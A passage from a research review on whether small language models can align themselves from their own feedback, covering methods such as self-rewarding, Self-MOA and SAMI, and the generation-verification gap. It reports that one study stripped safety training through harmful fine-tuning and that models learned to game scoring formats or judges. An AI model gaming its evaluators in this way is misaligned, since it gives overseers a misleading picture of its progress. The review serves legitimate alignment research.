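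Llama 2 could evidently learn from good feedback, since it gained ten points with an external reward model. Wang and colleagues used the benchmarks' correct answers to improve the reward model's labels, so this feedback was unusually well informed. Even so, the gain suggests that the quality of Llama 2's own preferences limited it more than any inability to learn from preferences.

CREAM, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, tries to detect unreliable preferences without an outside judge. The current model and its previous version both rank the same five answers. If their rankings often disagree, the preferences are probably noisy, and the model should learn less from them. Five answers form ten pairs. Suppose that the rankings agree on eight pairs and disagree on two. The measure of agreement, called Kendall's tau, is then (8 − 2) / 10, or 0.6, and CREAM converts it to a consistency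 rate:

consistency = (tau + 1) / 2 = 0.8

CREAM averages this rate over all the prompts and uses the average to weight the training. If the average is 0.8, the preferred order of each pair gets a weight of 0.8 and the reverse order gets 0.2. At 0.5, the two orders get equal weight, so training doesn't push the model toward either answer.

Under plain self-rewarding, the first two versions of Llama 3 had a consistency of only 0.39, so they disagreed on more pairs than they agreed on. CREAM raised consistency to 0.73, and to 0.92 in the next round. It also kept Llama 2 from collapsing, but that model finished only about one point above where it started. Using poor preferences better can therefore limit the damage without making the preferences much more informative.

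These tests have correct answers and the method uses no written principles, so they show whether a model can train on its own preferences. They are only indirect evidence of whether it can align itself with a constitution. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by researchers at Meta and two American universities, comes closer because it uses a written rubric, which awards up to five points for qualities such as relevance, completeness and clarity.

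The model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, wrote seven answers to each prompt and scored each answer eleven times. Averaging the eleven scores reduces noise. The model also acted as a "meta-judge", comparing two of its own assessments of the same answer to pick the more accurate one. These choices became preference pairs for improving its judgment.

Over four rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Ordinary self-rewarding reached 35.5% without the meta-judge, so most of the gain did not depend on it.

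This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who also tried scoring by prompt and saw performance fall in the first round. But the Meta experiment gave its model more help. The researchers started with a finished assistant and fine-tuned it on human rankings of answers to teach it how to score. Llama-2-70B-Chat, a larger model, wrote the prompts. To counter the judge's preference for long answers, the researchers chose the shortest answer among those with near-top scores. The two experiments also used different tests, and a model can write answers that GPT-4 prefers without getting more science questions right. The Meta result shows that an 8B model can score its own answers well enough to learn from them, at least after it has been trained on human rankings.

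### Learning the style of self-correction

Some small models learn the phrases of self-criticism without getting better at it. Sadasivan (2026), in *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, tried to train models of 0.6 to 2.3 billion parameters in habits such as checking their work and admitting uncertainty. Much larger models, including Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, wrote the training examples in four stages, one of them for critique. The small models therefore imitated other models' self-correction rather than learning from their own feedback.

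With answers limited to 1,024 tokens, Qwen3-0.6B scored 36.0% on HumanEval, a programming test, before training on 1,085 examples and 28.0% afterward. Its score had first appeared to double, from 14.6% to 29.9%, but Sadasivan found that the test had been cutting off answers at 512 tokens. An apparent 34-point gain on a test of self-awareness also disappeared when both models were judged under the same conditions.

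The trained model had learned to write phrases like "let me reconsider", but when told that its first answer was wrong, it recovered 7.5% of the time, down from 10.5% before training. If a model like this wrote critiques for its own training, the procedure would appear to run normally but teach it very little.

Larger models in the same range did no better. Qwen3-1.7B fell from 83.5% to 67.7% on a coding evaluation, partly because 89% of the teachers' responses were essays and the model began to answer coding questions with essays about code. A third experiment is stronger evidence because Sadasivan checked that the training answers contained the right facts. After Gemma 4 E2B, with about 2.3 billion effective parameters, was trained on questions about French cooking, the share of required facts in its own answers still fell from 45% to 38%. Sadasivan's explanation is that the style was easier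 to learn than the facts, because every training answer had the same warm, well-organised style while the facts varied.

Before any training, Gemma 4 E2B also sounded confident in about 91% of its answers about cooking, whether they were correct (53 of 58) or wrong (38 of 42). Under many constitutions, including the one behind Dromedary, a model should admit when it does not know. A model that sounds equally sure whether it is right or wrong produces few good examples of this to learn from.

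Sadasivan tested no models above 2.3B, and the results do not show that small models are unable to learn good behaviour from feedback. They do suggest that better examples are not always enough for small models, because the models tested mostly copied their teachers' style. Vicuna, which is much larger at 13B, did learn from a stronger model's examples.

### Better results with an outside judge or a reference answer

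Models in the same size range did much better when they were trained on their own answers and a separate model scored those answers. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters using a method called Self-MOA. They first removed the safety training from instruction-tuned models by fine-tuning them on about 15,600 harmful questions and answers.

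Self-MOA then runs in a loop. Versions of the small model expand a set of harmful prompts and disguise their intent, and the model under training answers them. Llama Guard 3, an 8B safety classifier, scores each answer for safety, and UltraLM, a 13B model, scores it for helpfulness. Self-MOA uses these scores to build preference pairs from the answers, about 1,000 for each stage of training. It also uses the prompts that succeed to train the models that write them, so the attacks adapt to the model under training.

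After five to eight stages, the models were 41.2% safer on sets of attack prompts, according to an automatic safety score, but 9.4% less helpful. Some loss of helpfulness on these prompts is expected, because the helpfulness score can reward a model for complying with a harmful request. On harmless prompts, helpfulness fell by 4.1%.

Saha and colleagues also trained the same models on about 70,000 comparisons from a human-supervised dataset. The models trained with Self-MOA were 17.1% safer on the attack prompts than those trained on the human-supervised data, and used as little as an eleventh of the data. The result does not depend on one flawed judge, because different models scored the responses in training and in testing, and human raters also preferred Self-MOA on safety.

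A 1B model can learn safer behaviour from its own answers when a larger model grades them. This is limited evidence for self-alignment, because the small models never judged their own answers and had been through safety training before Saha and colleagues removed it. Fine-tuning may have suppressed the earlier safe behaviour without erasing it, in which case the models had less to learn from Self-MOA than a base model would.

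*Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2025) uses reference answers from public datasets in place of a judge. Its method, STaPLe, also has the model write its own principles. The model answers a request, then sees the reference answer and proposes principles that could improve its first attempt, such as being more direct. Next, it revises the attempt under each principle with the reference hidden. STaPLe keeps the revision whose wording is closest to the reference, and discards the example if no revision is closer than the original. Finally, the model trains on the sequence of first answer, principle and revision.

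Ramji and colleagues ran four rounds on three instruction-tuned models. The table shows their scores on AlpacaEval 2, alongside three simpler approaches.

| Approach | Llama-3.1-8B | Granite-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.9 | 30.2 | 30.4 |
| Prompted to criticise and revise, no training | 26.1 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| Trained on the reference answers | 26.4 | 30.1 | 30.0 |
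| Trained on the selected revisions only | 31.8 | 35.6 | 37.8 |
| Trained with STaPLe | 33.4 | 38.4 | 40.2 |

Training the models on their own revisions helped when the reference answers were used to select the good ones, but training directly on the reference answers did not help any of the models. The models could therefore already write better answers than they usually gave. Training on the selected revisions alone, without training the models to state a principle first, produced between two thirds and three quarters of the total gain.

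Without that selection, the models gained little from self-criticism. Prompting alone made Llama-3.1-8B slightly worse and Qwen2.5-7B slightly better. Chacón Menke and Tan found the reverse for the same two models on harmful requests, where Llama repaired its answers far more successfully than Qwen. Removing the refusals probably explains part of this reversal, but the reversal is also a reason not to treat self-criticism as a single ability that a model of a given strength either has or lacks.

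### A base model with no judge

The most convincing small-scale success comes from SAMI, a method that uses no scores or critiques. Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* and applied it to Mistral-7B, a base model. They assumed that a base model already weakly connects a written principle with behaviour that follows it, and they trained the model to strengthen that connection.

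SAMI starts with several short constitutions, some of which contain opposites of the desired principles. One might ask for helpful and harmless answers, and another for helpful but harmful ones. The base model answers the same request under each constitution. Training then makes each answer more probable under the constitution that produced it than under the others. For each answer, part of the objective is to increase this quantity:

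log [probability under its own constitution / average probability under all the constitutions]

Suppose there are two constitutions, and an answer has a probability of 0.03 under its own and 0.01 under the other. (Real answers are far less probable, but only the ratio matters.) The average is 0.02, so the ratio of the first probability to the average is 1.5, and its natural logarithm is about 0.41. If the model ignored the constitutions, the two probabilities would be equal and the logarithm would be zero. The rest of the objective makes a similar comparison between different answers under the same constitution.

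The model never has to judge which answer is better. This may matter a good deal, given other evidence that small base models gain nothing from checking their own answers. The model does need to write noticeably different answers under different constitutions, because otherwise it has nothing to learn from.

Fränken and colleagues kept the training short because longer training could make the model produce gibberish. Each of the three rounds started again from the original base model and used answers generated by the previous round's model. The last round consisted of six updates on 768 examples.

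After a correction for length, GPT-4 judged the trained model's answers better than the base model's for 66% of people's requests for help and 77% of provocative requests. When asked how to pick a lock, the base model gave instructions, while the trained model recommended a locksmith. Against Mistral-7B-Instruct, the developer's own instruction-tuned version, the trained model won 54% of comparisons on requests for help and 57% on provocative requests. With 250 requests in each test, 54% is too close to half to count as a win, but matching the instruct model without any demonstrations or preference labels is still impressive.

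The main outside help was the principles, which Claude Opus, a much stronger model, wrote for the dialogue experiment. In a second experiment, on summarising Reddit posts, Fränken and colleagues compared principles written by Opus with principles written by Mistral-7B-Instruct. The trained model beat its base model 70% of the time with Opus's principles and 71% with Mistral's, so using the stronger model to write them made no difference. But in both cases the trained model won less than half of its comparisons with the instruct model.

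SAMI also has a more modest goal than Self-Align. The model learned to follow written principles more closely, but the constitution was still in the prompt during these tests, so they did not show whether the model would behave the same way without it.

In *An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings*, Govande (2024) wanted to apply SAMI to a wider range of tasks by training the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on its own answers to nearly 20,000 prompts in areas such as coding, science and roleplay. Govande found that the model's answers did not provide enough signal and switched to answers from the instruction-tuned version, but gave no figures for the failed attempt. Llama 3.1 8B is newer and slightly larger than Mistral-7B, so a lack of strength doesn't obviously explain the failure. The wider range of tasks and the different principles may have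 made it harder to produce contrasting answers.

The substitute data produced a narrow improvement. In 58% of comparisons, GPT-4 judged that the SAMI model followed its principles better than a conventionally fine-tuned model did. When GPT-4 compared the answers without reference to the principles, the two models did about equally well.

Govande had more success with Mistral-7B's own answers to mathematics problems. The model solved problems either concisely or step by step, and filters removed answers that looped or showed too little contrast. Nobody checked whether the solutions were correct. SAMI then raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 1.1 points, while ordinary fine-tuning on the step-by-step answers raised it by 3.2 points. This simpler procedure closely resembles the engraving stage of Self-Align, and it worked here on a 7B model.

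### What the small models did for themselves

Among small models, the source of the feedback is a better guide to success than parameter count. Models of 1 to 2 billion parameters improved under Self-MOA, while Gemma-2, at 9 billion, often failed to notice harm in its own answers. The largest and most consistent gains came when something outside the model helped select its answers, or when people had taught it how to score them. The clearest exception is SAMI on Mistral-7B, which does not require selecting answers.

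In the table, outside help means anything beyond the requests and the final evaluation that came from people or from another model.

| Work and model | Starting point | Source of feedback | Outside help | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Constitution or Collapse?*: Llama 3 8B | Base model tuned on GPT-4 text | Own critiques, then GPT-4o's preferences | Instruction data and preference labels | Attack success 71% to 42%; MT-Bench 6.05 to 5.46; repeated pleasantries |
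| Zhang: Llama 3 8B | Instruction-tuned | Own critiques, then GPT-4o's preferences | Preference labels, and cleaning by GPT-4o-mini | Stable training; no scores for the finished model |
| *Constitutional AI from Base Models*: Llama 3.2 3B | Base model | Own critiques and revisions | Six human-written answers | Attack success 88.75% to 87.92%, with only 42 pairs |
| Chacón Menke and Tan: four models, 7–9B | Instruction-tuned, refusals removed | Own critiques, no training | Earlier instruction tuning | Llama-based models reduced harm most; Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 often missed it |
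| Wang and colleagues: Llama 2 and Llama 3, about 7B | Tuned on human examples | Own probabilities | 3,400 human examples | Plain self-rewarding: 49.4% to 40.1% and 80.2% to 80.7%; CREAM reached 50.5% and 83.4% |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*: Llama 3 8B | Instruction-tuned | Own scores, and comparisons of those scores | Human rankings to teach scoring; prompts from a 70B model | AlpacaEval 2 from 22.9% to 39.4% |
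| Sadasivan: three trained models, 0.6–2.3B | Instruction-tuned | None of their own | Examples written by much larger models | Style copied, ability reduced; HumanEval 36.0% to 28.0% at 0.6B |
| Saha and colleagues: four models, 1–2B | Instruction-tuned, safety training removed | 8B and 13B evaluators | The evaluators and starting sets of attacks | 41.2% safer and 9.4% less helpful on attack prompts |
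| Ramji and colleagues: three models, 7–8B | Instruction-tuned | Similarity to reference answers | The reference answers | AlpacaEval 2 up by 6.5 to 9.8 points |
| Fränken and colleagues: Mistral-7B | Base model | Contrast between own answers under different constitutions | Principles written by another model | Beat the base model in 66–77% of dialogue comparisons and 70–71% of summaries |
| Govande: Llama 3.1 8B | Base model | Contrast between answers under different constitutions | Answers from the instruction-tuned version, after its own proved too weak | Followed principles better in 58% of comparisons; no general improvement |

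## How can one measure whether a model can improve itself?

Comparing a model before and after self-alignment shows whether it improved, but not always why. It may have judged its own answers well, learned the expected format, or benefited from a stronger model's labels. A more direct test is to check, before any training, whether the answers the model judges best are better than its average answer. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) defined a measure of this in *Mind the Gap* and calculated it for base models from 0.5B to 72B parameters.

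### The generation-verification gap

In this framework, a model writes many answers to each question, judges them, and then trains on the ones it rated highly. The generation-verification gap is the improvement that comes from the judging alone:

gap = average quality of the kept answers − average quality of all the answers

In mathematics, an answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong, so average quality is accuracy. The judge can be a different model from the one writing the answers. When they are the same, the gap measures how much the model could gain from its own judgments.

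A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, however good its judging. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which compares the gain with the room for improvement:

relative gap = gap / (best possible quality − average quality of all the answers)

They define it question by question and then take the average.

Self-improvement of this kind has three conditions. The answers must vary in quality, because a judge can't select the better ones if they are all equally good or bad. Judging must be informative, meaning that better answers have a higher chance of being kept. The update must also be faithful, so that the trained model performs about as well as the filtered answers it learned from. If training loses some quality, the guarantee is only that

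improvement ≥ gap − loss in training

With a gap of 3 points and a loss of 5, the model could end up 2 points worse.

The gap also depends on how quality is defined. Zhang's 8B model learned to repeat itself after training on revisions full of emojis, and measuring the gap only on harmlessness would not have revealed this. The gap does not apply directly to Self-Align or SAMI, because neither method selects answers by judging them.

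### How a gradual change can look like a threshold

Suppose a model answers well 30% of the time, and its judge accepts 80% of the good answers and 40% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge keeps 240 of the 300 good ones and 280 of the 700 bad ones. Of the 520 answers kept, 240 (46%) are good. The gap between this and the original 30% is 16 points. The relative gap divides those 16 points by the 70% of original answers that were bad, which gives 0.23.

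More than half of what this judge keeps is bad, but its choices still make the training data much better. The table shows the effect of worse judging when the model's answers stay the same.

| Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted | Kept answers that are good | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 46% | +16 points | 0.23 |
| 55% | 45% | 34% | +4 points | 0.06 |
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 0 | 0 |
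| 45% | 55% | 26% | −4 points | −0.06 |

A general formula explains the pattern. If p is the share of good answers, a is the share of good answers accepted and b is the share of bad answers accepted, then

gap = p × (1 − p) × (a − b) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Everything in this formula except (a − b) is positive, as long as the model writes some good answers and some bad ones. The gap is therefore positive when the judge accepts good answers more often than bad ones, and negative when it does the reverse.

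Suppose that judging improves gradually with size, so that successively larger models move from the bottom row of the table to the top. A researcher who recorded only whether self-training helped would see it harm the smallest model, do nothing for the next and help all the others. This would look like a threshold, even though no model had suddenly gained a new ability.

A judge's overall accuracy can hide this change of sign. A judge that rejects 90% of answers at random would classify about 66% of these 1,000 answers correctly, because most of them are bad. But its gap is zero, because it accepts good and bad answers at the same rate.

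### Results for small and large base models

Song and colleagues tested 21 base models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each model wrote 128 answers to each of 1,320 questions, with four worked examples in the prompt, and then judged each answer.

They tried several ways of judging answers. In multiple-choice judging, the model labels an answer "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the answer's score is the probability the model assigns to "Correct". In chain-of-thought judging, the model writes a short justification before giving a verdict or a score from 1 to 10. They also ran tournaments, in which the model compared answers in pairs until one was left. The table shows two of these methods for eight of the models.

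| Base model | Accuracy | Gap, multiple choice | Gap, written score | Relative gap, written score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | 11.3% | −1.4 | 0.0 | −0.1% |
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.2% | +3.4 | +0.6 | 1.6% |
| Llama-2 7B | 11.6% | +2.2 | +0.3 | 0.4% |
| Llama-3 8B | 45.7% | +5.3 | +2.1 | 6.2% |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 63.9% | −5.6 | +1.7 | 8.0% |
| Qwen-2 7B | 76.4% | +4.7 | +2.0 | 13.7% |
| Llama-2 70B | 48.4% | +4.9 | +3.4 | 12.2% |
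| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7% | +2.4 | +2.1 | 14.3% |

Song and colleagues conclude that small models cannot improve themselves. With almost every method, they found no positive gap for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B. They suggest that self-improvement requires a minimum level of reasoning and instruction following.

Their figures support this for only one of the three models, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, which has a negative gap under six of the eight judging variants they report and a gap below half a point under the other two. Qwen-2 0.5B has a positive gap under seven of the eight, with one as large as 4.6 points. Llama-2 7B never has a negative gap, though most of its gaps are small. Some of these values are only a few tenths of a point and are reported without error margins, so they may be noise, but the gaps of 2 to 5 points are less likely to be noise.

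Larger models also fail under some judging methods. Qwen-1.5 14B loses 5.6 points with one version of multiple-choice judging and gains 2.4 with another that uses a fixed score cut-off. A negative gap can therefore come from a poor judging method rather than a weak model. If the Qwen-1.5 family has a threshold on this test, it is probably between 0.5B and 1.8B, where most of the gaps become positive. Any threshold for Qwen-2 would be below 0.5B.

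In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) propose a more exact threshold. They used instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models and logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Each model judged its own solutions several times and was then trained with DPO on the clearest verdicts. In a second version, the model used its own feedback to revise its solutions. For comparison, Qi and colleagues also trained the models with verdicts from the answer key.

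| Model | Starting accuracy | Own verdicts, best setting | Own feedback and revisions | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

When the 1B model relied on its own verdicts, it got worse in three of the four settings. Qi and colleagues estimate that a model needs a starting accuracy of about 30% on these puzzles before its judgments do more good than harm. But they tested no model that started between 8% and 31%, so a threshold of 10% or 25% would fit the results just as well. Even with the answer key, the 1B model improved by less than five points, so poor judging was only part of its problem. Qi and colleagues also note that other researchers have improved 1.5B and 3B models this way, and suspect that success depends heavily on the task and the model family.

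### What grows with pretraining compute

The strongest pattern Song and colleagues found is that the relative gap grows with pretraining compute when models judge by writing a justification and a score. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount to the relative gap. The absolute gap shows no clear trend.

The relative gap rises partly because it is divided by a smaller error rate. Between Qwen-2 1.5B and Qwen-2 72B, the absolute gap for written scores fell from 2.8 points to 2.1, while the relative gap rose from 10% to 14%. The larger model was right much more often, so a smaller gain was a larger share of its errors. This can happen even when the judge stays the same. The judge in the worked example accepts 80% of good answers and 40% of bad ones. If 80% of the answers are good instead of 30%, the absolute gap falls from 16 points to 9, but the relative gap rises from 0.23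 to 0.44.

Keeping those acceptance rates steady is hard, however, because a better model's mistakes are more difficult to spot. Song and colleagues showed this by having Llama-2 and Qwen-2 models judge the answers of other models in their family. Stronger judges produced larger gaps on the same answers, but any given judge produced a smaller gap when the answers were stronger, and a weak judge did not reliably improve a strong model's answers. A large model whose gap on its own answers matches a small model's must therefore be the better judge.

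Compute still predicts the relative gap poorly across model families. Llama 3 8B had nearly as much pretraining compute as Llama 2 70B, and the two have similar accuracy on GSM8K. The relative gap is 6% for the 8B model and 12% for the 70B model when they write out a judgment with a score, but close to 10% for both when they only label the answer in a multiple-choice format. The trend with compute also largely disappears after instruction tuning. Song and colleagues did not find it in the chat versions of Qwen-1.5 or the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5, perhaps because developers had already trained those models in ways that affect judging.

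*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) finds that Qwen3 and DeepSeek reasoning models gain the most when a model from another family checks their answers and very little when they check their own. Strong models are more likely to accept a wrong solution that they or a related model wrote. They may also have checked their work while solving the problem, so a small gain from self-checking can be a sign that the model has already used its judgment.

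### Tasks where judging adds little

Judging isn't always easier than answering. Song and colleagues gave the models 3,610 trivia questions from the Natural Questions dataset, which mostly test factual knowledge. No model gained as much as one point from judging its own answers, and several lost one or two. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% correctly but gained less than a third of a point. Song and colleagues infer that a model either knows such a fact or doesn't, so judging adds almost no information.

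Even for facts, models can learn to recognise a correct statement before they can produce the fact. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found this in *The Future of Facts* when they fine-tuned models from four families on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The difference between the two abilities usually shrank with more training.

These findings are compatible because the two tests use different candidate answers. Davidson and colleagues gave the model both correct and incorrect answers and tested whether it accepted the correct ones and rejected the others. In self-improvement, the model selects from answers it wrote itself, so being able to recognise a correct answer helps only if it has written one.

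Sudoku should suit self-improvement better, since checking a completed grid is much easier than filling one in. Song and colleagues tested models on 288 four-by-four puzzles. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of them, and selecting among its own answers added 17 percentage points. Llama 3.1 70B gained 5.5 points and Qwen-1.5 72B gained 1.2. No smaller base model gained more than 0.6 points. But Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B got slightly worse, so even on this task a size of about 70B did not guarantee a gain.

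Song and colleagues suggest that most models' pretraining data included examples of people checking mathematics but few of people checking a Sudoku. They call this an after-the-fact explanation. If it is right, self-improvement depends on experience with the particular kind of judgment a task requires, and a single threshold for all tasks is unlikely.

### Why the gains run out

A positive gap does not mean a model can keep improving. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models of 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B on the GSM8K answers that the models themselves had judged correct. The gap fell almost to zero after two or three rounds, about as quickly in the largest model as in the smallest. With multiple-choice judging, tested on the 7B model, the gap disappeared after one round. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025)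 describes a similar slowdown mathematically, with progress that depends on the gap and weakens as it closes.

In the first round, the 7B and 14B models improved by more than their gaps predicted. They had learned to put the final answer where the scoring program expected it, which raised their scores without making them better at mathematics. Someone who only compared scores before and after training would have mistaken this gain for self-improvement.

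Repeated training also made the answers less varied. Song and colleagues measured this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers to a question is right. Training raised pass@k when k was small but lowered it when k was large. The model gave its usual correct answers more reliably but lost some rare ones, perhaps because its judge had rejected them. The loss also occurred when Qwen-1.5 72B judged the 7B model's answers, but not when an answer key did. A better judge that still makes mistakes is therefore not enough to prevent the loss.

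Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, offer a theory of this process, which they call sharpening. A model cannot create information it doesn't have, but it may be better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Sharpening trains it to more often give the answers it already rates highly. In the simplest version, an answer's rating is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it.

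The theory requires the most highly rated answer to have enough probability at the start. Huang and colleagues express this as a coverage coefficient:

coverage coefficient = average over questions of 1 / (probability of the top-rated answer)

The coefficient is 10 if that answer has a probability of 1 in 10 for every question, and 1,000 if the probability is 1 in 1,000. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers from the model and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples at least roughly proportional to this coefficient.

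The proof shows that the number of samples needed rises steadily as the answer becomes rarer, but testing with a fixed number of samples can make this look like a threshold. With 50 samples per question, the chance of drawing a particular answer at least once is 99.5% if its probability is 10%, about 39% if its probability is 1%, and about 5% if its probability is 0.1%. A weak model might therefore fail with 50 samples and succeed with 5,000. Huang and colleagues also prove that, for some simplified classes of model, reinforcement learning can avoid needing so many samples by deliberately exploring unlikely answers.

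Their experiments on reasoning tasks used instruction-tuned models. For most questions, at least one of 50 answers was correct, although this is a low bar on the yes-or-no and multiple-choice tasks. Picking the most probable of several answers beat ordinary random sampling in every case. It did not always beat the standard method of choosing the likeliest token at each step, and for Llama 3.2 3B more samples sometimes made the results worse. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model's poor performance, which made its own probabilities a bad signal. Training on the selected answers raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, by 19% on a set of harder mathematics problems, but by only 2% on GSM8K. (These are percentages of its original score.)

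The puzzle experiments by Qi and colleagues also support sharpening. Training made a model's first answer more accurate but left the chance of finding a correct answer among 32 attempts largely unchanged. Researchers disagree about whether training can do more than this. *Phantom Gains* (2026) cites several studies that favour sharpening and one arguing that prolonged reinforcement learning can add new abilities.

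The theory's most important assumption for self-alignment is that the answers a model rates highly are also good. If the model rates a bad answer highly, sharpening makes that answer more common. For example, training the base version of Mistral-7B on its most probable answers might well have reinforced its tendency to explain how to pick a lock.

### Do abilities really appear suddenly?

Zhang's description of self-improvement as "emergent" comes from a wider debate. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

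Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many sudden jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that a sum has a five-digit answer, and that the chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 70% to 90% as models grow. If the digits are independent, the chance of getting all five right is that number multiplied by itself five times:

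0.5⁵ = 3%, 0.7⁵ = 17%, 0.9⁵ = 59%

When a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, scores stay near zero and then rise steeply, while the average number of wrong digits falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern when GPT-3 models did arithmetic. Improvement was smooth when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, and a larger test set showed that even the smallest models did better than chance. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, were found with two all-or-nothing measures. One requires an exact match with the correct answer, and the other requires the correct option to have the highest probability.

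Critics reply that a smooth measure can fail to measure the ability in question. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gives the example of the Brier score, which measures the error in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. On questions with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on one option scores 1.5 on average, while a model that gives each option 25% scores a much better 0.75, even though both ignore the question. The paper also reports that some abilities still appear abruptly under smooth measures, once a model's pretraining error falls below a certain level.

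*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks such as modular arithmetic where changing the measure does not remove the jump in performance. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, the choice of measure explains some but not all reported cases, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and in models' internal representations.

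The GSM8K results show no obvious jump. With written scores, the relative gaps of the seven Qwen-1.5 models rise unevenly from the smallest model to the largest: −0.1%, 3.1%, 6.9%, 5.5%, 8.0%, 8.4% and 15.0%. The Sudoku results look more abrupt, but a solution presumably counts only if the whole grid is right, which is the kind of scoring that Schaeffer and colleagues warn about. Song and colleagues also tested no Qwen-2 model between 7B and 72B, so steady improvement over that range would look the same as a jump.

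Even if judging improves smoothly, the threshold would still matter, because training on the selected answers is likely to make a model worse when the gap is negative, whichever measure of judging a researcher prefers. Self-alignment could therefore have a practical threshold without being an emergent ability. A gradual trend in smaller models would help researchers estimate where the gap turns positive, which they could not do from smaller models if the change were sudden.

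### From mathematics to values

Nearly all of these measurements depend on an answer key. A constitution has none, so calculating the gap for it requires some other measure of quality. The obvious solution is to have people rate a few hundred answers and check whether the model's judgments select the answers those people prefer. The ratings would be used only for measurement, so training would still need no human labels.

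Human ratings are an imperfect measure because people disagree about what makes a good answer. Random disagreement makes the gap look smaller but does not change its sign. If raters mislabelled a quarter of the answers at random, a true gap of 16 points would appear as 8. A bias that the raters share with the model is more serious. If both prefer long answers, selecting longer answers will look like an improvement even when they are no better.

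*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026) measured the gap in creative writing, where there is also no answer key. Instruction-tuned Qwen3 models of 4B and 8B wrote several stories for each prompt and compared them in pairs to choose the best. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, judged the chosen stories better than ordinary ones more than half the time, even when the models had only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8B model.

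This is encouraging for self-alignment because it shows that small models can make useful judgments about quality even when answers aren't simply right or wrong. But it measures only agreement with GPT-5.2, and judging a story is different from judging whether an answer is honest or harmful.

The evidence on safety is less favourable. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) tested two reasoning models, of 7B and 8B, before and after safety training. Both learned to give safer answers to attack prompts. But the 7B model's judgements of whether an answer met a written safety specification stayed close to random guessing, and the 8B model's got worse with training. A model can evidently learn to behave safely without learning to recognise safe behaviour, and a model that judges close to chance would have a gap close to zero.

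Even in reasoning, gains shrink when answers are harder to check. Qi and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B on its own verdicts about a broader set of problems, including proofs and science questions without simple answers. The model improved by 1.6 points on one mathematics benchmark and 2.9 on another, compared with about ten points in the puzzle experiment. The researchers suspect it could not tell sound arguments from plausible but flawed ones, though the change in training problems could also explain the smaller gains.

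Another limitation is that the gap measures a judge before any model has been trained against it. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that only formal checkers, such as those for proofs and computer programs, remain reliable when a model trains against them for long enough. Its simulations show that an imperfect judge can still be useful for selecting answers. A judge whose scores correlated at 0.5 with true quality achieved half the gain of a perfect judge, even when choosing from 4,096 answers. Training is riskier than selection because the model can learn to produce whatever the judge overrates.

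When Motwani and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-4B for its scores on a fixed list of criteria, the scores kept rising, but the stories it wrote stopped getting better after a few hundred training steps. When they instead had an unchanging copy of the original model compare stories in pairs, and added a new criterion every 100 steps, the stories kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. People preferred the final model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

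## Is the limit the ability to judge and criticise answers?

Small models may fail at self-alignment because they cannot identify the flaws in their own answers. Their critiques would then miss those flaws, their preferences would be close to random, and training on either would improve them little. This explanation has good support in mathematics and factual questions, where even large models have often failed to find their own mistakes. It has less support for the kind of revision used in Constitutional AI, where writing critiques helped small models more than large ones.

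Judging an answer, criticising it and repairing it are different abilities. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a summary that places a story about a king in a medieval kingdom, when the story takes place in the video game Minecraft. A model that can judge will prefer a summary that mentions the game. A model that can criticise will write that the original summary leaves the game out, and a model that can repair will use this comment to write a better summary.

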